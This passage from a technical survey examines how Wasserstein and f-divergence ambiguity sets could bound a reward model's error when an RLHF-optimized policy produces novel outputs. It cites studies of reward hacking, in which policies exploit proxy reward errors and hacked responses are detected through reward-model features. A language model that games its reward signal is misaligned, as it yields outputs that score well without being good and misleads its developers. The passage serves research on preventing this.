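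A rare success is not always enough to start this process. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* that, for a simplified model, training reinforces an intermediate step only if choosing it makes a correct final answer more likely than avoiding it does. If a weak starting model too rarely finishes the problem after a correct step, training may settle on a worse method.

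### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Wu and colleagues compare a policy with its starting model, while Dai and colleagues compare a policy with the reward model's training data. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer to a question once in 1,000 attempts. That answer would almost certainly appear among 8,192 samples, but it has only a 0.2% chance of being one of the two responses that people compare for that question. If training makes the policy give this answer every time, the policy stays within what its starting model could produce, but the reward model has to score an answer that is missing from its training data for that question.

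In Dai's experiment, the proxy's training comparisons came from UltraFeedback rather than from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, so some of Alpaca-7B's responses might have been unlike the proxy's training data before reinforcement learning began.

Wu's results also count only correct answers, so they exclude any new kind of wrong answer, even one that a learned reward model would score highly. The finding that policies gain few new solutions is therefore not evidence that they find few new errors. In most of these experiments a program checks the answer, so the policy also has less opportunity to benefit from a reward model's mistakes.

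A policy can also find the reward model's errors without leaving the training data. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy can be badly wrong about outputs close to the starting distribution, for example if it rewards length without properly checking correctness. Ackermann and colleagues obtained better policies in summarization and chatbot tasks by giving more weight to the original comparisons that most resembled the current policy's responses. They needed no new responses or labels, which suggests that some of the reward model's errors came from fitting the existing data in the wrong proportions. An f-divergence set can represent that kind of reweighting.

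## How a Wasserstein ball admits novel outputs

Reweighting the training data can correct a reward model's errors on responses in that data, but not on responses missing from it. A Wasserstein ball, an ambiguity set defined by Wasserstein distance, can include policies that produce missing responses. This distance depends on how far probability has to move between outputs, so N's distance from A, B, C and D matters, but its nominal probability of zero does not.

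### Couplings and transport cost

The modeller first chooses a transport cost $c(y, y')$, the price of moving one unit of probability from output $y$ to output $y'$. The cost is never negative, and staying put is free. A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\gamma$ over pairs $(y, y')$ in which $y$ has distribution $P$ and $y'$ has distribution $Q$. It works as a transport plan, because $\gamma(y, y')$ is the amount of probability that moves from $y$ to $y'$. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

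$$W(Q, P) = \min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c(y, y')].$$

*A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) compares this to turning one pile of dirt into another with the least effort. Gao and Kleywegt allow the transport cost to be any power $p \ge 1$ of a distance between outcomes. The examples below use $p = 1$, so the transport cost is the distance itself.

Suppose A, B, C and D are all 1 apart, while N is 0.2 from D and 1 from the others. Moving a tenth of the probability from A to D gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ from the nominal one. Moving all of D's probability to N instead gives a distance of only $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, although the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the nominal one is infinite.

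If the distance between every two different outputs is 1, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. Total variation is therefore a Wasserstein distance as well as an f-divergence, and its distance between outputs treats all novel outputs alike.

### Occasional and exclusive use of a novel output

Consider a policy that produces N with probability $s$ and otherwise follows the nominal probabilities. One plan takes a share $s$ of each training output's probability and moves it to N. Its cost is $s$ times N's mean distance from the data, so the policy is in the ball if

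$$s\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[c(y, N)] \le \rho.$$

If the distances are finite, some positive $s$ satisfies this however small the radius $\rho$ is. Every output at a finite distance therefore has positive probability under some policy in the ball. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* gives this as a reason to use Wasserstein sets for rare failures that may not appear in the data.

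For a policy that always produces N, the only possible transport plan moves all the probability to N, so the policy is in the ball only if N's mean distance from the data is at most $\rho$. In the example this distance is $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.92$. A ball of radius 0.02 therefore excludes this policy, but it includes the one that produces N 2% of the time and otherwise follows the nominal probabilities. It also includes the policy that replaces D with N and so produces N 10% of the time.

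A policy can also produce only novel outputs and still be close to the data. Suppose each training response has a paraphrase 0.01 away. A policy that produces these paraphrases in the nominal proportions is 0.01 from the sample, so the ball of radius 0.02 includes it. An f-divergence set could include this policy only if it included every other distribution too.

### The largest loss within reach

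The robust value again reduces to a minimization over one number $\lambda$. Take any $Q$ in the ball and a cheapest plan $\gamma$ for reaching it. The plan's average cost is at most $\rho$, so for every $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] \;\le\; \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\ell(y') - \lambda c(y, y')] \;\le\; \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P}\Bigl[\sup_{y'}\{\ell(y') - \lambda c(y, y')\}\Bigr].$$

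The second step replaces each destination $y'$ with the one that maximizes the expression in braces. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the smallest of these upper bounds is exact:

$$V(\rho) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Bigl\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P}\Bigl[\sup_{y'}\{\ell(y') - \lambda c(y, y')\}\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The theorem holds for any nominal distribution, discrete or continuous. The radius must be positive, and the loss must satisfy a mild continuity condition and grow no faster than the transport cost.

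We can read $\lambda$ as a penalty per unit of transport. Each training output's probability goes wherever the loss minus the total transport penalty is greatest. When $\lambda$ is high, all the probability stays where it is, and more of it moves as $\lambda$ decreases.

The supremum in the Wasserstein dual ranges over every possible output, so it includes losses at novel outputs. The KL dual has no such term because it averages a function of the losses at training outputs only.

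In the example, with a radius of 0.02, the best $\lambda$ is anywhere between 10 and 47.5. At those prices A, B and C stay where they are and D's probability moves to N, so the formula gives

$$0.02\lambda + 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.1\,(10 - 0.2\lambda) = 1.07.$$

When N is 50 from every training output, moving probability from A to N raises the mean error by $10/50 = 0.2$ per unit of probability times distance, compared with 0.5 for moving it from A to D. The worst distribution therefore moves 0.02 from A to D, and the robust value is $0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13$. The table compares the two cases.

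| Radius | Robust value, N near D | Largest probability of N | Robust value, N far away | Largest probability of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.07 | 10% | 0.13 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 18% | 0.17 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 4.87 | 48% | 0.32 | 0.8% |
| 0.92 | 10 | 100% | 0.504 | 1.8% |
| 50 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% |

When N is far away, the worst distribution puts no probability on it until the radius exceeds 0.9. The guarantee still covers N, because the ball of radius 0.02 contains policies that produce N once in 2,500 responses, and 0.13 is a valid bound on their mean error. If N's error were 1,000 instead of 10, the robust value at that radius would rise to 0.52. The policy that always produces N has a mean error of 10, but it is outside the ball until the radius reaches 50.

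For a sample of $n$ outputs, Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one supported on at most $n + 1$ outputs. In that distribution, each sampled output's probability either stays where it is or moves entirely to one other output, except that one sampled output's probability may be split between two outputs. Probability from different sampled outputs can move to different novel outputs. With a bounded f-divergence, all the probability placed outside the sample goes to the output with the largest loss anywhere.

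### A bound from the steepest rate of change

Often nobody can search every possible output for the supremum, but it may be possible to limit how quickly the loss changes. Suppose that for every training output $y$ and every output $y'$,

$$\ell(y') - \ell(y) \le L\, c(y, y').$$

Setting $\lambda = L$ in the dual makes staying put the best choice for every training output, so the supremum is just $\ell(y)$. Hence

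$$V(\rho) \le \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell] + L\rho.$$

This is called the Lipschitz bound. When the transport cost is a distance, $L$ is the maximum rate at which the loss rises with distance from a training output.

With N near D, the steepest rise is from D to N, at $9.5/0.2 = 47.5$. For a radius of 0.02, the bound is $0.12 + 0.95 = 1.07$, which equals the robust value. For a radius of 0.1, the bound is 4.87, far above the robust value of 1.87, because only D has such a steep rise nearby.

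Gao and Kleywegt also allow for sudden jumps in the loss. If two outputs' losses can differ by up to $L$ times the distance between the outputs plus a constant $M$, the bound becomes the nominal mean plus $L\rho + M$. This could matter for text, where deleting the word "not" may greatly change a response's quality. But $M$ does not shrink with the radius, so if such an edit can change the loss by 5 points, the bound is at least 5 above the nominal mean even for a tiny ball.

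The Lipschitz bound limits how much the proxy error can differ between similar outputs, an assumption that an f-divergence guarantee lacks. The sample cannot establish that limit. The steepest rise in the sample is 0.5, from A to D. A developer who set $L$ to 0.5 would calculate a bound of 0.13 at radius 0.02, whether N was near D or far away. If N was near D, the true robust value would be 1.07.

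The exact dual has the same requirement, because it uses the loss at every possible output. Inventory problems meet this requirement because a formula gives the cost of any level of demand. But a proxy error depends on true quality, which nobody has measured for unjudged outputs.

### Comparisons with f-divergence sets

Kuhn and colleagues write that early work on sets around a nominal distribution assumed finitely many outcomes, and that later researchers used optimal transport to extend these sets to continuous outcomes. Gao and Kleywegt, who were among those later researchers, compare the two kinds of set in several examples.

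One example concerns a photograph taken with a device that loses contrast. Each image is summarized by its histogram, the share of pixels at each of 256 gray levels. The table gives the distances from the low-contrast histogram to the true histogram and to the histogram of an image too dark to show much detail.

| Distance from the low-contrast image | True image | Dark image |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 5.05 | 2.33 |
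| Wasserstein distance, in gray levels | 30.7 | 84.0 |

Any KL set large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one, but a Wasserstein ball with a radius of 40 includes the true image without the dark one. KL divergence compares the share of pixels at each gray level separately, so it ignores whether a pixel is slightly or far too light. The example suits Wasserstein distance especially well because losing contrast moves pixels to nearby gray levels, and the distance is calculated from the differences between gray levels.

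Another comparison uses a newsvendor problem in which demand is a whole number from 0 to 100 and each unit of unsold stock or unmet demand costs 1. Gao and Kleywegt drew 50 or 500 observations from either a binomial distribution centred on 50 or a geometric distribution truncated at 100, which puts most of its probability on low demand. They compared a Wasserstein set with one based on reversed KL, choosing each radius so that the set contained the true distribution with probability above 95%.

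For binomial demand, the worst distribution in the reversed KL set had a large spike at 100, especially with 50 observations, although the true probability of that demand is $2^{-100}$. The spike falls on the most costly unobserved demand, so its position depends on the arbitrary limit set on demand. A limit of 200 would have put it at 200. The worst distribution in the Wasserstein set had smooth tails and two humps, one at low demand and one at high demand.

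Gao and Kleywegt judged these distributions by how realistic they looked. They did not report whether the Wasserstein set led to cheaper orders.

In a third example, a decision fails badly because every future outcome is novel. An operator can switch a system on or off over a period of length 1. Running it costs 10 per unit of time, and each customer who arrives while it is on brings in 1. If the operator optimizes against recorded arrival times, the best plan is to switch the system on only at those instants, which costs nothing and catches every recorded customer. Real customers arriving a moment earlier or later would find it off.

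All the distributions in a KL set around the records use the same recorded times, so a KL set would not help. In a Wasserstein set, arrivals can shift slightly, so the operator has to keep the system on for a while around busy times. Gao and Kleywegt tested this with ten simulated records. The best plan for the true process was to run the system from 0 to 0.1, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.9, and the robust plan was fairly close.

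### Rare failures in a network

*Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* studies events that may be absent from the data. In its main example, a planner buys capacity on the links of a small network before knowing which of three intermediate nodes will fail. Failures are independent and rare, and a failed node makes all its links unusable. Each unit of unmet demand costs 1,000. The best plan puts a capacity of 100 on every link.

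A planner who minimized average cost over the sample needed at least 1,000 observations to come within 5% of the best expected cost. Smaller samples often lacked the failures that justify extra capacity.

The study then used a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.001, where the distance between two outcomes is the number of nodes whose states differ. Even if no node fails in the sample, the ball includes a distribution in which one node fails with probability 0.001. If that failure left 100 units of demand unmet, it would add $0.001 \times 100 \times 1{,}000 = 100$ to the expected cost, so spare capacity elsewhere could be worth buying. The robust plans performed much better than the sample-average plans and varied less from sample to sample.

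At every radius, the plans from total variation sets cost at least as much as the sample-average plans. The worst distribution in each set puts its novel probability on complete failure, when no capacity helps, so the planner has no reason to prepare for a single failure.

In larger tests on power grids and network design, the study reports improvements of up to 20% over sample-average and classical robust methods.

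The radius of 0.001 did not come from a confidence guarantee. The study proves that the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

$$\rho \ge D\sqrt{\frac{m \ln(n+1) + \ln(1/\beta)}{2n}},$$

where $m$ is the number of possible outcomes, $n$ is the sample size and $D$ is the largest distance between two outcomes. The three-node network has $m = 8$ and $D = 3$. For 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 0.51, more than 500 times the radius in the experiment. The study notes that an earlier formula could give needlessly large radii, and that the researchers who derived it suggested testing several values on held-out data instead. That works for rare failures with a fixed distribution, but held-out training responses don't show how far an optimized policy will move.

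### When the ball is too large

The robust value can be infinite at every positive radius $\rho$. Suppose the transport cost is distance and the loss is the squared distance from a training output. Moving a probability of $\rho/t$ from that output to one at distance $t$ has a transport cost of $\rho$ and raises the mean loss by $\rho t$, which grows without bound as $t$ increases. With a radius of 0.02, the increase is 20 for $t = 1{,}000$ and 20,000 for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$.

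Gao and Kleywegt prove that the robust value is infinite whenever the loss grows faster than the transport cost in this way. They recommend choosing the power $p$ large enough to prevent this. With squared distance, the transport cost of the same move would be $\rho t$ instead of $\rho$.

Even when the robust value is finite, there may be no worst distribution. If all the nominal probability is at zero and the loss is the amount by which an outcome exceeds 5, putting probability $\rho/t$ at distance $t$ gives a mean loss of $\rho(1 - 5/t)$. This approaches $\rho$ as $t$ grows but never reaches it, so the robust value is a limit over ever rarer and more distant outcomes.

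If text has a maximum length, there are finitely many possible responses, so the worst-case expected error is finite as long as each response's error is finite and different responses are some minimum distance apart. It can still be too high to be useful. At a radius of 0.02, one response with an error of a million and a distance of 1 from every training response would raise it to about 20,000.

A ball can also be so large that it contains every distribution, which turns the problem into classical robust optimization. This happens once the radius reaches the diameter, the largest distance between two outputs, because no transport plan can move probability farther than that. It can happen sooner, when the radius reaches the greatest mean distance of any output from the data. With N near D, the diameter is 1, but a radius of 0.92 is enough.

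A ball may need a radius close to that point to contain a continuous source distribution. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the Wasserstein distance between a continuous distribution in $d$ dimensions and a sample of size $n$ shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$ on average. In 20 dimensions, halving the distance takes about a million times as much data. A smaller ball may still give a valid bound on the mean loss, as small f-divergence sets do, but only for the distribution that generated the sample.

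### Sets that both reweight and move probability

An optimized policy may change the mix of its responses and also word them in new ways. Three kinds of set allow for both.

Liu and colleagues smooth the KL divergence using either a Wasserstein distance or the related Lévy–Prokhorov distance. Roughly, the smoothed divergence doesn't count small movements of probability and measures only the reweighting that remains, so a finite sample can be close to a continuous distribution. They seek an estimate that is at least as high as the true expected loss for every possible decision at once, with a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

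When there are finitely many outcomes, they prove that the KL set is the smallest closed, convex ambiguity set that achieves this. With infinitely many outcomes, they construct a case in which it fails even though the loss is continuous. The smoothed sets work for any positive amount of smoothing, but the modeller still has to choose that amount, the distance used for smoothing, and the radius.

Sinkhorn sets add a KL term to the transport cost. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, define the Sinkhorn discrepancy, which with the nominal distribution as one of its two reference distributions is

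$$\min_{\gamma}\ \bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c(y, y')] + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\gamma,\, P \otimes \eta)\bigr\}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the strength of the KL term, $\eta$ is the other reference distribution over outputs, and $P \otimes \eta$ is the joint distribution of independent draws $y \sim P$ and $y' \sim \eta$. The KL term is infinite for any policy that is not absolutely continuous with respect to $\eta$. The support restriction therefore returns, but the modeller now chooses the distribution that determines it.

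An equivalent description has two steps. The first replaces each training output $y$ with a random output $y'$, drawn with probability proportional to $\eta(y')\,e^{-c(y,y')/\tau}$. The second reweights these random outputs within a KL limit, keeping the total weight from each training output fixed.

In the example with N near D and $\tau = 0.1$, suppose $\eta$ gives all five outputs equal probability. The first step then gives N a probability of about 1.2%. If $\eta$ gives N a probability of one in a million and splits the rest equally, N's probability after the first step is about one in 18 million. If $\eta$ gives N zero probability, the set excludes N at every radius. A language model with an untruncated softmax would be a natural choice for $\eta$, but it could give N an extremely low probability. The modeller must also choose $\tau$, the transport cost and a radius, and if the radius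 is too small the set is empty.

Blanchet and colleagues propose a third kind of set, which charges separately for reweighting and for moving. Each training output starts with a weight of 1, and the average weight must stay at 1. Moving an output from $y$ to $y'$ and changing its weight to $w$ costs

$$\theta_1\, w\, c(y, y') + \theta_2\, f(w), \qquad \frac{1}{\theta_1} + \frac{1}{\theta_2} = 1,$$

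where $f$ is the function that defines an f-divergence, in the version whose minimum is at 1. For KL divergence, the robust value is

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Bigl\{\lambda\rho + \lambda\theta_2 \ln \mathbb{E}_{P}\Bigl[e^{\,\ell_{\lambda\theta_1}(y)/(\lambda\theta_2)}\Bigr]\Bigr\}, \qquad \ell_{\lambda}(y) = \sup_{y'}\{\ell(y') - \lambda c(y, y')\}.$$

This nests the Wasserstein dual inside the KL dual. The supremum finds the most damaging destination for each training output, and the exponential then gives more weight to the outputs with the most damaging destinations. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, nothing can move and the set is an ordinary KL set. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, the weights are fixed and the set is a Wasserstein ball.

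When N is near D, the radius is 0.1 and $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 2$, the robust value is about 1.68. All of D's probability moves to N, increasing from 0.1 to 0.16 as it moves. At the same radius, the robust value is 0.19 with the KL set alone and 1.87 with the Wasserstein ball alone.

Blanchet and colleagues illustrate the method on a classifier trained on 32 points in a plane. As the radius grew, the worst distribution moved more points to the wrong side of the classifier's boundary and gave more weight to those farthest from the correct side. They also show that the calculation is a manageable convex problem for some simple losses, such as the maximum of several linear functions. The modeller has to choose $f$, the transport cost, the radius, and $\theta_1$, which determines $\theta_2$.

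## What makes a transport cost meaningful

The running example assumed that N is at distance 0.2 from D. For real text, a developer has to choose a rule that gives a distance to every pair of responses. That choice determines which policies a Wasserstein ball covers and how useful its guarantee is.

### What the cost has to do

Suppose a policy is at Wasserstein distance $W$ from the data, and the proxy error rises by at most $L$ per unit of distance. By the Lipschitz bound, the policy's mean error is at most the nominal mean plus $LW$. Doubling every distance would double $W$ and halve $L$, leaving their product unchanged, so the bound doesn't depend on the units of distance.

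The bound is useful if it improves on what the developer already knows. With N near D, the policy that always produces N is a distance of 0.92 from the data, and the error rises by at most 47.5 per unit of distance, so the bound is about 43.8. This is worse than the developer's existing knowledge that no output has an error above 10. A good cost would put optimized outputs close to the data, and the proxy error would change slowly over that distance.

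Harmless changes also need a low transport cost. Suppose a policy rewords every training response without affecting its quality or score. If each rewording has a transport cost of 0.3, a ball needs a radius of 0.3 to include this policy. With N near D, that ball also includes policies that produce N up to 38% of the time, and the robust value is 3.87. If each rewording has a transport cost of 0.01, a radius of 0.01 is enough, N's share is at most 5%, and the robust value is about 0.6.

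The ideal cost would be the difference in proxy error, $|e(y) - e(y')|$. Then $L$ would be 1, and moving between outputs with the same error would have zero cost. But a developer who could calculate this cost would already know the error of every output and would not need a guarantee, so practical costs are substitutes for it.

### When every change costs the same

The 0/1 cost is 1 for any change and 0 for no change. The optimal plan then moves only the probability that has to move, so the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. A policy that rewords every response and a policy that writes only gibberish are both at distance 1 from the data. Replacing an f-divergence with a Wasserstein distance therefore helps only if the cost puts some novel outputs closer to the data than others.

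Kuhn and colleagues describe a cost that lies between the 0/1 cost and an ordinary distance. Moves up to some threshold cost 0, and every longer move costs 1. A threshold of zero gives the 0/1 cost. With a threshold of 0.2 and N near D, D's probability can move to N at no cost, so the robust value is 1.07 even at a radius of zero. This cost might suit a developer who can tell which changes are small but can't grade the larger ones.

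### Whether the label moves too

Reward models learn from responses paired with labels, such as a person's rating. Many Wasserstein methods move the response and keep its label, which assumes that people would judge the moved response the same way as the original. This assumption is natural in image recognition, where changing a few pixels rarely changes what a photograph shows. Kuhn's group links robust optimization to adversarial training, which trains a model on slightly altered inputs chosen to mislead it.

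A small edit to a text can reverse how people rate it. Suppose a medicine is dangerous with alcohol, and people rate the response "This medicine is not safe to take with alcohol" at 0.9. Deleting "not" would lower their rating to 0.1. If the method keeps the old label, a reward model that scores the edited response at 0.9 appears to have no error, although its true error is 0.8. A reward model that correctly scores it at 0.1 appears to be wrong by 0.8, so training would push its score up towards 0.9.

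The triangle inequality separates what the method controls from what it assumes. For a response $y$ moved to $y'$,

$$|\hat r(y') - r(y')| \;\le\; |\hat r(y') - r(y)| + |r(y) - r(y')|.$$

Robust training with fixed labels limits the first term on the right, which measures sensitivity to rewording. The second term is the change in true quality, which the method treats as zero.

A cost can instead charge for changing the label. Write $z$ for the rating and $d$ for the distance between responses. A simple choice is

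$$c\bigl((y,z),(y',z')\bigr) = d(y,y') + \kappa\,|z - z'|.$$

If $\kappa$ is infinite, the labels cannot change. If $\kappa$ is finite, the average rating can change by up to $\rho/\kappa$ within a ball of radius $\rho$. If the loss is $|\hat r(y) - z|$ and the reward model's score changes by at most $G$ per unit of $d$, then the robust value is at most the nominal mean plus $\rho\max\{G, 1/\kappa\}$.

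This bound is useful because $G$ depends only on the reward model, which the developer can examine. The unknown quality still matters, but now it affects the radius. If deleting "not" is a move of 0.1 and $\kappa$ is 1, the full cost is $0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9$. A policy that always makes this kind of change is therefore 0.9 from the data instead of 0.1, and the developer can't calculate that distance without knowing how far the quality fell.

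*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* takes the opposite approach to fixing labels. In its employment example, the distribution of people's characteristics in the new state is known, and the Wasserstein set lets their earnings shift at a cost equal to the size of the shift. That distribution must still be absolutely continuous with respect to the one in the original trial. For a reward model, the equivalent would be new judges who rate familiar responses differently. Guarding against that is useful, but the set would still exclude new responses.

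### Reward models and rewording

Current reward models are often sensitive to rewording, so it is worth guarding against. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. The changes, which should preserve either the meaning or the ranking, include paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in Python programs.

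In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the incorrect one puts it under a heading. One of the changes swapped the two formats, which cut accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%. This suggests that the reward model had been relying partly on the format.

Wu and Yasunaga's group also trained a reward model with an extra term that penalizes it for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table gives the accuracy of this model and of one with standard training.

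| Category | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The extra term helped with changes the model had never seen in training, but it lowered accuracy on the original text in every category. In the safety category, accuracy on the changed text also fell, so the smaller drop from original to changed text isn't an improvement.

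Ordinary paraphrases lowered the standard model's accuracy less than the other changes did, by 5 to 12 points compared with 9 to 22. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports a more reassuring result, that the models' preferences persist when the responses are paraphrased.

Rankings can hide changes in scores. A rewording that raises both scores equally leaves the ranking unchanged, but an optimizer would still benefit from it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) looks directly at the scores of models that judge how well a robot has carried out an instruction. It keeps the robot's recorded behavior fixed and rewords the goal, so any spread in the scores must come from the wording. Keeping the label is safe in this design if the goals are equivalent.

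All these tests check whether a score stays the same when it should, so a reward model that gave every response the same score would pass them all. Wu and Yasunaga's group therefore describe their work as complementary to tests that change the meaning and check whether the score changes.

### Distances between texts

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Deleting "not" from the warning about alcohol takes one word edit. Replacing the warning with "Avoid drinking during treatment" takes nine, although the advice is the same. So a ball large enough to include a policy that always makes the harmless replacement also includes one that always makes the dangerous deletion.

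Edit distance can also be large when a reader would notice nothing. One of the changes in *reWordBench* replaces Latin letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, and each replacement counts as an edit.

Sentence embeddings seem more promising, but they may still miss small changes that matter. An encoder converts each text into a list of numbers, and training places texts with similar meanings close together. The replacement warning would probably end up near the original, but so might the warning without "not", since it shares the topic and almost all the words. Long responses make this worse. One wrong digit in the final answer of a three-page solution may barely change the embedding, even though it makes the solution incorrect.

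Wu and Yasunaga's group used an encoder to check some of their changes to texts, including the deletion of a random word. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the embeddings of the old and new texts. They say these changes aren't guaranteed to preserve meaning, and a deleted "not" could easily pass such a check.

### The reward model's own features

A developer could instead measure distance between the reward model's internal features. The model converts a response $y$ into a list of features $h(y)$ and typically calculates the score from them with a linear formula, $\hat r(y) = w \cdot h(y) + b$. Responses with close features then have similar scores.

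True quality can differ between responses with identical features. Suppose a bad response has exactly the same features as a good one, G. The distance between them is zero and their scores are equal, so the bad response's proxy error exceeds G's by the full difference in quality. No finite $L$ allows the error to rise over zero distance. The transport cost would therefore fail to separate the bad response from good data, just as the reward model does.

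Features can still reveal that a response is unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's hidden features from the text of a response. The training data were a language model's ordinary answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so they expected the network to predict poorly on atypical responses. They then generated up to 512 answers to each test question and chose one by high reward score, low prediction error, or a combination of the two. Each cell gives the best accuracy across the numbers of answers tried, then the accuracy with 512.

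| Test | Reward score | Combination | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Choosing by reward score alone got worse as the number of answers grew, and penalizing unusual answers prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. The penalty helped much less when the small network predicted the features of a random network instead, so the reward model's features seem to contain relevant information. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward score worked best, which suggests the reward model was a poor guide to those problems. The prediction error is a single number for each answer, not a distance between two answers, so it would need further work to serve as a transport cost.

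Miao and colleagues found features less reliable. In their own reward model's features, reward-hacked responses stood out, but in a standard reward model's features, outliers were more scattered and often weren't reward hacking.

A small distance can be misleading too. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a language model on preference data, each held more tightly to its starting point than the last. The tightest copy's responses had features closest to the average of the reward model's training data. But when the researchers then optimized all three copies against a group of reward models, the tightest had the most accumulated reward hacking, scoring 146 on their measure, compared with 43 for the middle copy and 31 for the loosest.

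This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in a given order by chance one time in six, and the second stage of training also penalized the tighter copies more. The measure counts only the times when, after rescaling, the proxy reward was above true performance, and for most of each run it was below. Still, the result fits the theoretical point that familiar features don't rule out a large error.

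### Costs learned from data

Data can help to decide which differences matter. Suppose two features of a response have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 among ordinary responses. A response that differs from the average by 5 on the first feature is quite typical, while one that differs by 1 on the second is ten standard deviations away. Ordinary Euclidean distance ranks them the wrong way round. Mahalanobis distance corrects this by using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features:

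$$d(y, y') = \sqrt{\bigl(h(y)-h(y')\bigr)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bigl(h(y)-h(y')\bigr)}.$$

When Miao's group compared distances on one model and dataset, Mahalanobis distance, which includes this correction, separated reward-hacked responses from normal ones. The two kinds of response overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for almost all of them.

A covariance matrix records how responses vary but not how their quality varies. A developer could ask people to compare pairs of responses, then fit a cost that is small for equivalent responses and large for responses whose proxy errors differ. This would estimate the ideal cost $|e(y) - e(y')|$, but it has the same weakness as the reward model. The fitted cost is reliable for pairs like those people judged, and an optimizer may find a response unlike any of them.

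The developer could check a transport cost directly by judging some of the optimized policy's own responses. They could then calculate how quickly the error rises between the training data and these responses, and reject the cost if the error rises too steeply. Optimizing again could lead to different responses, so the developer would have to repeat the check.

### A Wasserstein penalty on the policy

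*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual KL penalty on a policy with a Wasserstein penalty based on semantic distances. In its example, the reference policy nearly always outputs "cat" when describing a picture of a small cat, while one new policy outputs "kitten" and another outputs "table". KL divergence is infinite for both new policies and Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both, but Wasserstein distance is smaller for the policy that outputs "kitten".

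The method compares the two policies' probabilities for the next token at each step. The transport cost $C_{ij}$ is the Euclidean distance between tokens $i$ and $j$ in the reference policy's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. An exact Wasserstein distance would require solving a large linear program at every step, so Na's group add an entropy term of strength $\tau$, similar to the KL term in a Sinkhorn set. The calculation then has four steps:

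1. Set $K_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\tau}$, which is large for similar tokens.
2. Start with $u_i = v_j = 1$ for all tokens.
3. Replace each $u_i$ with $\pi(i)/\sum_j K_{ij}v_j$, then each $v_j$ with $\pi_0(j)/\sum_i K_{ij}u_i$, and repeat about ten times. The products $u_i K_{ij} v_j$ approach a transport plan between the policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_0$.
4. Subtract a multiple of $\tau \ln u_i$ from the reward whenever the policy produces token $i$.

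(The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm in the last step, but its dual formula implies a plus.) The penalty is high when the policy gives a token much more probability than the reference policy gives to that token and its neighbors. To save time, the method keeps only each token's 512 nearest neighbors, the 128 most likely tokens under each policy, and the token produced. Training takes 2.5% longer than with KL.

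Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on summarization and dialogue. They asked GPT-4 to compare its responses with those of a version trained with a KL penalty. They tuned the strength of each penalty separately. Forward KL is their name for the usual KL penalty with its arguments swapped.

| Penalty | Wins against KL, summaries | Wins against KL, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 60.8% | 61.6% |
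| Chi-squared | 54.0% | 34.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 20.4% | 42.4% |
| Total variation | 5.2% | 37.6% |
| Forward KL | 4.0% | 56.4% |

The advantage was smaller with other models, with win rates of 56.0% for a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters and 53.2% for Gemma-7B. If the Gemma figure comes from 250 comparisons, like the main results, it is within sampling error of an even split. It also isn't clear that the advantage comes from a more accurate distance. Thirty rounds of the calculation should be more accurate than ten, but the win rate on summaries was 60.8% with ten rounds and 53.6% with thirty.

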